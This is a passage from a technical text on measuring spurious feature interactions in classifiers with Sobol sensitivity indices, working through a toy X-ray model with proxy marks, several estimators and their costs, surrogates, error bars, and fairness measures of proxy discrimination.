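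The mixed part exists because the marks change how the model uses the opacity. An opacity normally raises the score from 0 to 1, but it has no effect when all three marks are present. An auditor who computed only $\underline{S}_P$ would miss half of the variance that involves the marks.

The shares depend on how common the opacity is. If it appears in a fraction $q$ of images, the mixed share is $q/(1-q)$ times the share of the marks alone. With an opacity in one image in ten, the shares become about 41% for the opacity, 53% for the marks and 6% mixed. They change even though the model hasn't, because most patients now have clear lungs, and in those patients only the marks can affect the score.

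The indices also depend on which output is audited. The original score $c+x_1x_2x_3$ has no mixed part, but a decision that flags every score above 0.5 is identical to the override model. A mixed share in the decision can therefore come from the threshold.

### From a share to an effect

If the proxies have a large share, the auditor can check whether they act separately or jointly. The sum of their individual Sobol indices is their separate contribution, and the rest of $\underline{S}_P$ comes from interactions among them. In the override model, each of the seven sets of marks has $\tfrac1{63}$ of the total variance, so the marks' 11.1% is made up of 4.8% from single marks, 4.8% from pairs and 1.6% from all three. The mixed share divides in the same way, with the opacity added to each set.

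The indices do not show who is harmed. A third model, the "veto" model $c(1-x_1x_2x_3)$, ignores an opacity when all three marks are present. When each feature is present half the time, it has the same three shares as the override model, but it misses sick patients, whereas the override model flags healthy ones.

A direct on/off contrast settles the matter. The auditor takes a sample of images, adds all three marks to each, removes them all again, and compares the scores separately for patients with and without an opacity:

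| Model | Cue alone | Proxies alone | Mixed | Effect of marks, clear lungs | Effect of marks, opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $c+g$ | 69.6% | 30.4% | 0% | +1 | +1 |
| Override, $c+(1-c)g$ | 77.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% | +1 | 0 |
| Veto, $c(1-g)$ | 77.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0 | −1 |

These effects are in units of the score and do not change if the marks become rarer. Repeating the contrast with only one or two marks would show no effect in the override model, which confirms that the override requires all three marks.

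### Choosing the input variables

If a model takes a table of patient records, the auditor can label each column as a proxy feature or an intended cue. An X-ray contains only pixels, so the auditor first has to define variables, such as whether there is a letter in the corner.

The easiest option is to use attributes already recorded, such as the hospital or scanner make. But the network doesn't receive these as inputs, so the auditor can only group images by attribute and compare the average scores. A difference between hospitals could come from the marks on their images or from their patients.

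The auditor can avoid this problem by generating the variation. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of one weld image. They ran a defect classifier on 1,000 versions, fitted a polynomial to the logit, and computed the Sobol indices from the polynomial's coefficients. For a second classifier, which checks the emblems on BMW cars, they physically varied the lighting and angle and took 100 photographs. The interaction of brightness and rotation had the largest index for this second classifier, 0.403.

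A few such variables are far easier to analyse than thousands of pixels. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) also combines all the parameters of one type of alteration into a single variable. (The paper's "ordinary Sobol index" of a set is the closed index.) Similarly, someone auditing an X-ray model could avoid listing every intended cue by treating the patient's original image as one variable that stands for $C$, with the marks pasted onto it forming $P$.

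Unlike pasting, masking doesn't require the auditor to know which feature to test, because it only hides parts of the image or text. But a masked region doesn't always match a feature. A grid can isolate a letter in the corner, but not a scanner's noise pattern, which covers the whole image.

High-level concepts are a possible alternative. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heat maps of important regions helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation the thesis considers is that a heat map shows which regions influence the network but not what the network detects in them. The thesis therefore introduces CRAFT, which extracts recurring concepts from the network and scores their importance. The auditor still has to decide whether each concept is a cue or a proxy, and an extracted concept could easily combine the two.

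The variables can even be components inside the network. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, studied how language models recall facts. They replaced a component's output either with zero or with its output on a similar prompt, called the donor, and measured

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y_{\text{replaced}})^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)} ,$$

where $Y$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. This has the form of a total index. The choice of replacement matters a great deal. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked the first layer's feed-forward block first among 24 groups of components, while a standard ranking based on zeroing placed it ninth.

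It isn't obvious what an internal component represents, but the choice of donor prompts can help to identify it. When the donor and original prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as "is a citizen of"), swapping that block's output gave an index of 0.214. The index fell to 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject and to 0.081 when they shared a relation, so the block mostly carries information about the relation. An auditor could likewise choose donors that differ from the original only in a suspected proxy.

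### Sobol indices from masks

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted Sobol indices to masks. Their method explains a network's prediction for one image, and needs only the network's outputs:

1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid, so that there are $d=121$ regions. A mask assigns each region a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the region unchanged and 0 replaces it with a plain baseline colour. Values in between fade it.
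2. Draw two independent tables of masks, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. Fel and colleagues used $N=32$ and drew the masks from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than random draws.
3. For each region $i$, make a table $A^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing column $i$ with the one from $B$.
4. Apply every mask to the image and run the network on the results. This takes $N(d+2)$ model calls, or 3,936 here.
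5. Estimate the two indices of each region, with $\hat V$ as the variance of the outputs for $A$:

$$\hat S_i=1-\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(B_j)-f(A^{(i)}_j)\big)^2,\qquad \hat{\overline S}_i=\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(A_j)-f(A^{(i)}_j)\big)^2 .$$

6. Enlarge the grid of total indices to the size of the image to get a heat map.

One formula compares the rows of $A$ and $A^{(i)}$, which differ only in region $i$, so any change in the output must involve that region. The other compares the rows of $B$ and $A^{(i)}$, which have only region $i$ in common. The less their outputs differ, the more of the variance that region explains by itself.

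A region whose total index is much larger than its first-order Sobol index takes part in interactions. Fel and colleagues found that, in a photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was visible. A region's two indices do not show which other regions it interacts with, so an auditor looking for a conjunction still has to search over sets of regions.

Total indices have no sign, so Fel and colleagues also offer a signed version. They hide each region on its own and attach the sign of the resulting change to its total index. This can fail when a rule accepts any one of several marks. If an image has more than one, hiding just one changes nothing, so there is no sign to attach.

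For text, the method keeps or deletes whole words, deleting half of them on average. This worked poorly on film reviews. Fel and colleagues tested each ranking by deleting words in order of importance and measuring how quickly the BERT classifier's score fell, where a lower result is better. The Sobol ranking scored 0.662, while a ranking based on deleting one word at a time scored 0.531. The researchers attribute the poor Sobol result to the frequent removal of critical words, and it improved to 0.527 when the method deleted far fewer words. The audit distribution, here the share of words deleted, thus mattered more than the choice between single deletions and Sobol indices.

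### One image or a whole population

A Sobol index computed by masking parts of an image describes only that image. Suppose an auditor of the override model could remove the opacity and each mark separately, and kept each with probability one half. For an image with an opacity and all three marks, the indices would again be $\tfrac79$, $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac19$. For an image with clear lungs and all three marks, the marks would account for all the variance. For an image with an opacity and only two marks, the marks would account for none of it. For an image with clear lungs and two marks, the score would always be 0, so there would be no variance to divide.

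All of these results are correct, but each describes only a particular image. Masking can only remove what is there, so masking an image with two marks can't reveal a rule that requires three. Averaging the indices over many images doesn't give the population's indices either. Each image's indices are shares of the variance in its own score, so an image whose score barely changes counts as much in the average as one whose score ranges from 0 to 1.

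Auditing a population requires varying the images too. In the design with pasted marks, the auditor samples a new patient's image each time and then samples the marks independently. The variance now includes differences between patients, and $\underline{S}_C$ measures how much of the variance they explain. Kharyuk and colleagues do something similar by including variables that select the class and the part of the dataset.

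A single-image explanation is the right tool if a patient disputes a diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier needs the population audit, ideally with separate results for different patient groups, because a rule that affects only a few patients will account for a small share of the overall variance.

### Fairness measures as sensitivity indices

Proxies cause a similar problem in fairness research. A company may remove a protected attribute such as ethnicity from its model, but the model can still use other features as proxies for it. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) shows that several common measures of fairness are also sensitivity indices.

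Write $D$ for the protected attribute and $X$ for all the other features. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of $D$, and the closed index of $D$ measures how far the group averages depart from it:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}(f\mid D)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} .$$

The total index, $1-\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}(f\mid X))/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, measures direct discrimination, where the model uses $D$ itself. It is zero for any model that does not receive $D$. Because $X$ and $D$ are correlated, the closed index can be larger than the total index, which is impossible with independent features. If the total index is zero and the closed index is large, the model treats the groups differently through other features.

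*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that this difference isn't necessarily illegitimate. Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $D$ equal 1 with probability $X$ and 0 otherwise, and let a customer's expected cost be $\tfrac12+X+D$. An insurer that ignores $D$ and predicts costs as well as possible will charge $\tfrac12+2X$. The slope on $X$ doubles because $X$ also helps predict $D$.

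The closed index of $D$ for this price is $\tfrac13$. If the insurer instead averages the cost over both values of $D$ with the same weights for everyone, the price is $1+X$. This price does not use $X$ to guess $D$, but its closed index of $D$ is also $\tfrac13$, because rescaling the output or adding a constant does not change a closed index.

Lindholm and colleagues therefore measure proxy discrimination separately. They count a price as free of proxy discrimination if it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the expected costs for each value of $D$, where the weights are fixed and sum to at most 1. Their measure is the mean squared distance from the actual price to the nearest such price, divided by the variance of the actual price. It is $\tfrac14$ for $\tfrac12+2X$ and zero for $1+X$. To find which features are responsible, they compute Sobol indices for the difference between the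 actual price and the nearest price free of proxy discrimination.

In a motor insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims, proxy discrimination made up only about 0.28% of the variance in prices that ignored ethnicity, but it was much higher among young drivers of one ethnic group. The approach requires a model of what each customer should cost, so it too depends on someone specifying the legitimate use of the features.

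Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, divide a fairness gap among features and sets of features. Within each group, they use functional ANOVA to split the variance of the model's yes-or-no output. This variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's yes-rate, so dividing each part by $1-p$ gives parts that add up to $p$. They then subtract one group's parts from the other's to get contributions that add up to the difference in yes-rates. Unlike Sobol indices, these contributions can be negative.

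Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that approves people for health insurance based on fitness and income. Age is not an input, but the tree approves 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people. Fitness contributes 0.355 to this gap of 0.53, income contributes 0.098 and their interaction contributes 0.055. The small remainder is estimation error. Ghosh and colleagues then lowered the income threshold for people with low fitness, which nearly closed the gap. Fitness still contributed 0.322, but income now contributed −0.388.

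Measuring inputs as a set also matters for protected attributes. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. Race and gender each have a closed index of zero, but the pair has a closed index of 1. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) also argues for measuring interactions among sensitive inputs, using Shapley-based scores that do not require independent inputs.

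### Proxies that nobody labelled

The split into $C$ and $P$ covers only the proxies the auditor knows about, which is the most serious objection to it. Suppose the auditor of the override model pastes letters and tags onto real X-rays but has never noticed the scanner's noise pattern. Half the original images contain this pattern, so it becomes part of $C$. The intended cues' apparent share rises from 77.8% to 81.0%, and the proxies' apparent share falls from 11.1% to 4.8%. The mixed share rises to 14.3%, but the auditor would probably interpret this as an interaction between the marks and the opacity.

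To account for unlabelled content as a separate category, the auditor can compute the closed index of all labelled features together, here the opacity, the letter and the tag, and subtract it from 1. The remaining 12.7% of the variance must involve unlabelled content. In practice, the auditor can collect images with the same labelled features and check how much their scores still vary. Real patients differ in many legitimate ways, so the remainder will rarely be zero, and the auditor can't tell from it which unlabelled features are involved.

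An auditor who knows which hospital each image came from can run another check, based on the fairness indices, by computing the closed index of the hospital among patients with clear lungs. This index can pick up the combined effect of proxies that nobody has listed, although differences between the hospitals' patients would also contribute to it.

Such a check requires a record of the attribute, which is often missing for protected attributes. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that models can in effect reconstruct a forbidden attribute from neutral features, so leaving it out of the data does not stop a model from using it. Leaving it out does make an audit harder. Lindholm and colleagues note that a neural network can estimate the costs they need even if only some policies include the attribute.

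No index can detect a proxy that never varies in the audit. If all the original X-rays come from scanners without the noise pattern, the override model's score depends only on the opacity. The letter, the tag and the unlabelled remainder then all have indices of zero. The override rule would take effect only when a hospital installed the other make of scanner.

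## How many model calls does it take to measure one interaction?

If an auditor already suspects a particular set of three marks, the best estimator runs the model on eight versions of each sampled input. A few thousand model calls are enough for the toy X-ray classifier. Calculating the same interaction by subtracting closed indices can take about a thousand times as many calls.

### Pick-freeze estimation

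The standard way to estimate Sobol indices is *pick-freeze*, in which the auditor runs the model on pairs of inputs that share the values of some features and have independent values for the rest. The mask method of Fel and colleagues is one version. The general version uses the same tables, $A$, $B$ and $A^{(i)}$ (a copy of $A$ with column $i$ from $B$), but each row is an input from the audit distribution instead of a mask.

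The total index of feature $i$ again comes from the squared differences between the outputs for $A$ and $A^{(i)}$. For the closed index, the auditor can use the outputs for $B$ and $A^{(i)}$, whose corresponding rows share only feature $i$. The auditor multiplies these outputs row by row, averages the products, subtracts the squared mean output and divides by the total variance.

If two inputs share only $x_i$, their outputs are independent once $x_i$ is fixed, so the average product of their outputs is the average of $\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_i)^2$. Subtracting the squared mean leaves the variance of $\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_i)$. For example, take the score $c+x_1x_2x_3$ with $c=0.5$ and each feature present half the time. The expected score is 0.5 without the mark $x_1$ and 0.75 with it, so the average product is 0.40625. The squared mean is 0.390625, and the difference is $\tfrac1{64}$, the variance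 of the main effect.

This is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so the estimate is noisy. With $N=1{,}000$, its standard error is about 0.012, or 75% of the true value. The squared differences for the same mark have a relative error of about 8%. They are zero whenever $x_1$ makes no difference, whereas the products also vary with the opacity.

*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) likewise found that pick-freeze estimates of closed indices are good for large indices and poor for small ones, and recommended them for indices above 0.4. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, tested a partial remedy that subtracts the output for an unrelated input before multiplying, which takes three calls per pair of inputs instead of two. For the same number of calls, the three-call method was about 2.5 times as efficient as the two-call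 method for a set of features with 2% of the variance, but half as efficient for a set with 50%.

### The cost of each order

As with the masks, computing all the first-order and total indices takes $N(d+2)$ model calls. With 50 features and $N=1{,}000$, that is 52,000 calls. The tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that $N$ can be a few thousand, so real audits may need several times as many calls.

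To measure pairwise interactions, the auditor adds $d$ more tables, $B^{(j)}$, each a copy of $B$ with column $j$ from $A$. Matching rows of $A^{(i)}$ and $B^{(j)}$ have the same values only for features $i$ and $j$, so the products of the model's outputs on those rows give the closed index of the pair. Subtracting the two main effects leaves the interaction. This takes $N(2d+2)$ calls, or 102,000 in the example, and covers all 1,225 pairs.

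The smaller design already contains some information about pairs. The rows of $A^{(i)}$ and $A^{(j)}$ differ only in features $i$ and $j$, so their squared differences give the total index of the pair. The superset importance of the pair then follows without further calls:

$$\Upsilon_{\{i,j\}}^2=\sigma^2\big(\overline S_i+\overline S_j-\overline S_{\{i,j\}}\big).$$

Replicated designs, which reuse the same feature values in a different order, need even fewer calls. Da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023) note in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels* that these designs can estimate all first-order and second-order indices with $2N$ calls for any number of features $d$. Estimating total indices this way still takes more calls as $d$ grows.

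Reusing model calls can also make estimates less accurate. Hoyt and Owen compared ways of estimating the mean dimension, which is a sum of total indices. Drawing fresh inputs for every feature takes $2Nd$ calls, about twice as many as comparing each input with $d$ altered copies of itself. But when features share inputs, one unusual output affects the estimates for all of them, and these errors can add up. Fresh inputs can therefore be more efficient for a product of features that occasionally take extreme values, as rare marks do. The kurtosis of an on/off mark, which measures how extreme its rare values are, is 1 at a prevalence of 0.5 and about 8 at 0.1. For Hoyt and Owen's digit classifier, however, a method that reuses calls worked best.

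Measuring interactions of every order requires running the model on all $2^d$ ways of mixing a row of $A$ with a row of $B$, which takes $N\cdot2^d$ calls in total. With 50 features and $N=1{,}000$, this is about $10^{18}$ calls. Even *sensobol*, a software package for sensitivity analysis (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021), only computes effects up to third order. An auditor looking for larger conjunctions therefore has to choose which sets of features to test.

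### Why subtraction is noisy

The interaction of three marks is an alternating sum of closed indices. Writing $\tau_u^2=\sigma^2\underline S_u$ for the closed index before division by the total variance,

$$\sigma_{123}^2=\tau_{123}^2-\tau_{12}^2-\tau_{13}^2-\tau_{23}^2+\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2+\tau_3^2 .$$

When each mark is present half the time, this is $\tfrac7{64}-\tfrac9{64}+\tfrac3{64}=\tfrac1{64}$. Because the values largely cancel and their errors don't, the error can be larger than the interaction itself. If the auditor estimates each of the seven closed indices from its own 1,000 pairs of inputs, the result has a standard error of 0.032, about twice the size of the interaction. The problem is worse for larger sets, because an interaction of order $k$ is a sum of $2^k-1$ such terms.

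### The Liu–Owen estimator

In 2006, Liu and Owen published a formula that avoids this problem by doing the subtraction inside the square. Let $x$ and $z$ be two independent inputs, and let $x_v{:}z_{-v}$ be the *hybrid input* that takes the features in $v$ from $x$ and all others from $z$. Then

$$\Upsilon_u^2=\frac1{2^{k}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{v\subseteq u}(-1)^{k-|v|}f(x_v{:}z_{-v})\Big)^2\Big],\qquad k=|u| .$$

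Gao and Zhao call the expression inside the square an interaction contrast. For a pair of features, it is the effect of changing both together minus the effects of changing each alone. A set of $k$ features has $2^k$ hybrids, so each pair of inputs requires $2^k$ model calls.

For the three marks, the eight hybrids all have the same value of $c$, four with a plus sign and four with a minus sign. The opacity therefore cancels exactly, leaving

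$$(x_1-z_1)(x_2-z_2)(x_3-z_3).$$

This contrast is $+1$ or $-1$ if $x$ and $z$ differ in all three marks, and 0 otherwise. Each mark is present half the time, so one pair in eight gives a non-zero contrast. The mean square is therefore $\tfrac18$, and dividing it by 8 gives the superset importance of $\tfrac1{64}$.

The next table compares four estimators of the three-way interaction on this example, each with a budget of about 14,000 calls:

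| Estimator | Calls per repetition | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Closed indices, separate inputs for each | 14 | 208% |
| Closed indices, same inputs for all | 9 | 50% |
| Bilinear | 6 | 16% |
| Liu–Owen | 8 | 6% |

Using the same inputs for all the closed indices cancels much of the error. But this estimator still multiplies the contrast by the score of another input, which brings back the noise from the opacity. Owen's bilinear estimator instead multiplies two smaller contrasts, one for $x_1$ and one for the pair $x_2,x_3$. The estimator in the top row would need about 15 million calls to match the Liu–Owen estimator's 6%.

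The Liu–Owen estimator measures superset importance, while the others measure $\sigma_{123}^2$ alone. The two quantities are equal here because the marks do not interact with the opacity. In the override model, where the marks matter only if the lungs are clear, superset importance is twice $\sigma_{123}^2$ because it includes the four-way interaction with the opacity. Auditors usually want superset importance, since a conjunction is still spurious when its effect depends on another feature.

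Owen also compared a bilinear estimator of superset importance with the Liu–Owen estimator for sets of four features. The Liu–Owen estimator took 16 calls per pair of inputs instead of 7. Even after accounting for the extra calls, it was about 15 times as efficient for a set with 3.3% of the variance and 2,710 times as efficient for a set with 0.015%. Because the Liu–Owen estimate is an average of squares, it can't be negative, and it is exactly zero if no interaction contains the set.

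### Rare marks

If each mark appears in one X-ray in ten, two random inputs differ in a given mark with probability 0.18. They differ in all three with probability $0.18^3$, so only 0.58% of pairs give a non-zero contrast. An auditor who draws 10,000 pairs, using 80,000 model calls, can expect about 58 such pairs, so the estimate will have a relative error of about 13%.

Pasting the marks onto half the images gives the same relative error with far fewer model calls, about 3,300 (411 pairs). But this estimates a different quantity, because the superset importance rises from 0.0007 at a prevalence of 0.1 to 0.0156 at a prevalence of 0.5.

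For on/off marks, the auditor can skip most of these model calls. If $x$ and $z$ have the same value for any mark in the set, the hybrids form identical pairs with opposite signs, so the contrast is zero for any deterministic model. Skipping these cases reduces the 80,000 calls to about 470 without changing the estimate.

The auditor doesn't need to wait for suitable pairs either. If mark $j$ has a known prevalence $p_j$, then

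$$\Upsilon_u^2=\mathbb{E}\big(\Delta_u^2\big)\prod_{j\in u}p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the contrast across all $2^k$ combinations of the marks on one image. The auditor takes a random image, makes the eight versions, computes $\Delta_u$ and repeats this for more images. The precision now depends only on how much $\Delta_u^2$ varies between images. For the score $c+x_1x_2x_3$ it is always 1, so a single image would be enough. In the override model it is 1 for patients with clear lungs and 0 for the others. If half the patients have clear lungs, about 59 images and 470 calls give a relative error of 13%, however rare the marks are.

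The auditor can reuse the same calls for any prevalence of the marks, because only the product at the front of the formula changes. The auditor can then report the interaction for both the hospital's real prevalence and an artificial one of 0.5. The formula still assumes that the marks are independent of each other and of the rest of the image.

This shortcut relies on features with two values. For a continuous feature, such as image brightness, two random values almost never match, so there are no pairs to skip. The auditor can still sample the important values more often and weight the results to correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample* (2022) describes an adaptive version, which uses earlier samples to choose where to sample next, and estimates Sobol indices as one application.

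### Using data the auditor already has

Sometimes the auditor can't choose the inputs and has only a file of past X-rays and their scores. *Given-data* estimators work from such a file without new model calls, and the same $N$ existing calls can be used for any number of features.

To estimate a first-order index, *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) sorts the data by one feature and multiplies each output by the next output in the sorted list. Neighbouring rows have almost the same value of that feature and unrelated values of the others, so they act like a pick-freeze pair. Sorting the same data by each feature in turn gives all the first-order indices.

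Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, estimate the closed index of a set of features by finding nearest neighbours in all of the features at once and averaging the products of their outputs. Neighbours become more distant as the set grows. For one or two features, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. For five features, their guarantee is much weaker, and halving the error could take about 32 times as much. Da Veiga and colleagues put the limit for the square-root rate at three features. Da Veiga and colleagues' own estimator, which weights nearby points, reaches this rate for sets of any size, but the model has to be smoother as the set grows.

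Chatterjee and colleagues compute an interaction by subtracting closed indices, so the noise described above returns. Pick-freeze makes few assumptions about the model but requires control over the inputs. Given-data methods don't need that control but make stronger assumptions, and *Efficient influence functions for Sobol' indices under two designs of experiments* (2024) notes that the most precise ones usually require either few features or a very smooth relationship between the features and the output.

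Because each mark is either present or absent, the auditor can group the X-rays by their exact combination of marks and compare the average scores. However, some groups are small. If each mark appears in one X-ray in ten, a file of 10,000 contains about ten X-rays with all three. The opacity alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average for those ten has a standard error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to detect an effect of one point but not to measure a small one. The count of ten also assumes that the marks occur independently, which they rarely do in hospital data.

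Given-data methods are most useful for screening many features. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. It divides the range of each input into bins and compares the variance of the output within the bins with its overall variance. The results depend on how the bins are chosen. In one test, bins with equal numbers of samples gave a clearly biased index even with 100,000 samples, because the output changed quickly within the wide outer bins. Portone and colleagues estimate only first-order indices, since given-data estimates of total indices need far more samples. Their method would therefore miss a conjunction whose main effects are small, as happens when the marks are rare.

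### Surrogates

A *surrogate*, or emulator, is a simpler model that the auditor fits to a limited number of outputs from the original. The auditor then calculates the indices from the surrogate, which takes very little computation.

An emulator can greatly reduce the number of model runs needed. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) tested several methods on a model of material strength with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total indices as a Fourier-based method with two million runs. Pick-freeze with nearly 1,000 runs was fairly reliable, but its estimates were much more uncertain. The emulator was the most accurate method until tens of thousands of runs were available, when the Fourier method became more accurate.

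Some surrogates provide the functional ANOVA terms directly. Polynomial chaos, which Bahr and colleagues used for their weld images, writes the output as a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the audit distribution. Each polynomial belongs to one set of features, so the Sobol index of a set is the sum of its squared coefficients divided by the sum for all sets. But the number of polynomials, $(d+p)!/(d!\,p!)$ for $d$ features and a maximum degree of $p$, grows quickly. With 50 features, it is 1,326 for degree 2 and 23,426 for degree 3, the lowest degree that can represent a product of three marks.

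*Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) replaces the fixed polynomials with neural networks and keeps only interactions of up to two features. That may be fine for many physical systems, but the surrogate assigns no variance to three-way interactions, even if the original model has them. When the marks are rare, this leaves out most of the rule's variance.

Gaussian processes, which predict the output for an input by comparing it with inputs whose outputs are known, can also give an exact formula for each feature set's Sobol index. Lu and colleagues compute the index from the surrogate's average prediction. On a dataset with eight features, two main effects and one pairwise interaction explained over 99% of the variance, whereas an earlier additive model had used an eight-way interaction. Their method can include higher-order interactions, but the number of terms again grows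 with the maximum order.

*Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) measures interactions of every order with a single network. The method trains the network so that its mixed derivative with respect to all the inputs matches the original function. The network is then an integral of that function, so averaging over some of the features only requires its values at the corners of their range. In five dimensions this takes 32 evaluations of the network, compared with at least 10,000 for ordinary numerical integration. But repeated differentiation limits the method to about ten inputs, and on a small eight-input dataset about concrete, its prediction error was about 40% higher than an ordinary network's.

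Sobol indices computed from a surrogate describe the surrogate, not the original model. A surrogate that explains 99% of the variance in the model's output could still miss the spurious conjunction entirely, because the conjunction accounts for only 0.4% of the variance when the marks are rare. Francom and Nachtsheim therefore plot the unexplained variance beside the interactions. They found two pairwise interactions that accounted for 6% and 3% of the variance, and all the others were small compared with the variance their surrogate left unexplained.

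A random sample of 1,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of containing none with all three rare marks, and a surrogate fitted to such a sample can't learn what happens when the marks occur together. The auditor should therefore include this combination deliberately. For a few suspected marks, though, the Liu–Owen estimator needs so few calls that a surrogate offers little benefit. Surrogates make more sense when each call is expensive or the auditor wants to examine many sets.

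### Error bars

The Liu–Owen estimate is an average of independent values, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. In the example with 10,000 random pairs and rare marks, a typical audit finds 58 non-zero contrasts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43 to 73, which corresponds to a superset importance between 0.0005 and 0.0009. Estimates that subtract a squared mean are more complicated, and Owen suggests the bootstrap or a similar method for them. The bootstrap repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. All the hybrids from one pair of inputs must be resampled together, because their outputs are related.

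The simple formula fails when non-zero contrasts are rare. With only 100 random pairs, 56% of audits would find no non-zero contrasts and report an interaction of 0 with a standard error of 0. It would be more accurate to report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of pairs have a non-zero contrast. If no contrast can exceed one point, the superset importance could still be as high as 0.0037, five times its true value.

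A confidence interval computed from a surrogate should also account for the surrogate's error. Running the surrogate a million times makes the sampling error negligible but doesn't improve the fit. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) extends the usual theory for pick-freeze intervals to surrogates. Francom and Nachtsheim instead compute the indices for many surrogates that are plausible given the data, and report how much the results vary.

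The meaning of a test result also depends on the null hypothesis. Chatterjee and colleagues provide a fast test that needs no bootstrap, but its null hypothesis is that the closed index is zero, so a single mark with a main effect is enough to reject it for the whole set. *Test comparison for Sobol Indices over nested sets of variables* (2022) tests whether adding features to a set increases its closed index. An increase doesn't establish an interaction either, because an added feature might act alone.

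### Testing many sets

An auditor with 50 marks could test 19,600 sets of three. If the sets share hybrids, testing them all takes 20,876 model calls per pair of inputs, or about 21 million for 1,000 pairs. If none of the sets interacted, a noisy estimator with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 980 of them.

Portone and colleagues had a similar problem with first-order indices. In a model with 1,000 inputs, most of which had almost no effect, the estimated indices added up to far more than 1. They used the negative estimates, which can only be noise, to judge how large the noise was, and ignored any index smaller than four times that amount.

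The Bonferroni correction is a more general solution. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which widens each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to about 4.7. To make the intervals as narrow as before, the auditor needs nearly six times as many pairs of inputs, a modest increase for testing thousands of sets. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) derives a similar result for polynomial surrogates, where the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of indices.

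The Liu–Owen estimator gives no false alarms for sets that don't interact, since all their contrasts are zero. But in a real neural network almost every set interacts slightly, so the auditor should decide in advance how large an interaction has to be to matter, and test whether the estimate exceeds that threshold after correcting for the number of sets tested. The largest of thousands of estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the auditor should measure it again with fresh inputs before reporting its size.

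## How can an unknown high-order conjunction be found?

With 100 features, there are 75,287,520 sets of five. Even if the sets share hybrids, the Liu–Owen estimator would need about 79 million model calls for a single pair of inputs. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular set therefore needs a way to rule out most sets without testing them. The best current methods search for five-way interactions among 100 features with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of calls, but they rely on assumptions that some conjunctions violate, and they usually explain one input at a time.

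### Screening features and pairs

The search that takes the least computation starts with single features. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that an input with a low total index is unimportant, so the auditor can freeze it at a default value.

Suppose an auditor can paste any of 100 marks onto an X-ray, each with probability one half, and the score is $c+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$. Computing the first-order and total indices with $N=1{,}000$ takes 102,000 model calls. Each of the five marks in the product has a total index of about 5.6% and a first-order index of 0.35%. The other 95 marks have a total index of zero, so the auditor has to examine only the 31 nonempty subsets of the five.

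Screening works less well for rare marks. In the earlier rule with three marks, each mark is present in one X-ray in ten, and redrawing one of them changes the score in only 0.18% of rows, or about two rows in 1,000. In about a third of audits of this size, at least one of the three marks would have an estimated total index of exactly zero. If the auditor then froze that mark as absent, the rule could never apply, and the other two marks would also look harmless.

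Total indices also don't show which features interact with each other. The scores $x_1x_2x_3+x_4x_5x_6$ and $x_1x_2x_4+x_3x_5x_6$ have identical first-order and total indices. The superset importance of the pair $\{1,3\}$ distinguishes them, because features 1 and 3 interact only in the first score.

Adding a feature to a set can never increase the set's superset importance, so the auditor can also rule out many sets at once. If a pair has a superset importance of zero, so does every larger set that contains the pair. *META-ANOVA* (2024) uses an importance score with this property to discard in one step all higher-order interactions that contain a given set.

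The calls from the first screening also give the superset importance of every pair. In the five-mark example, about eight rows in 1,000 contribute to the estimate for each pair of marks from the rule. Ten of the 4,950 pairs survive. The auditor then tests only the larger sets whose pairs all survived: ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five.

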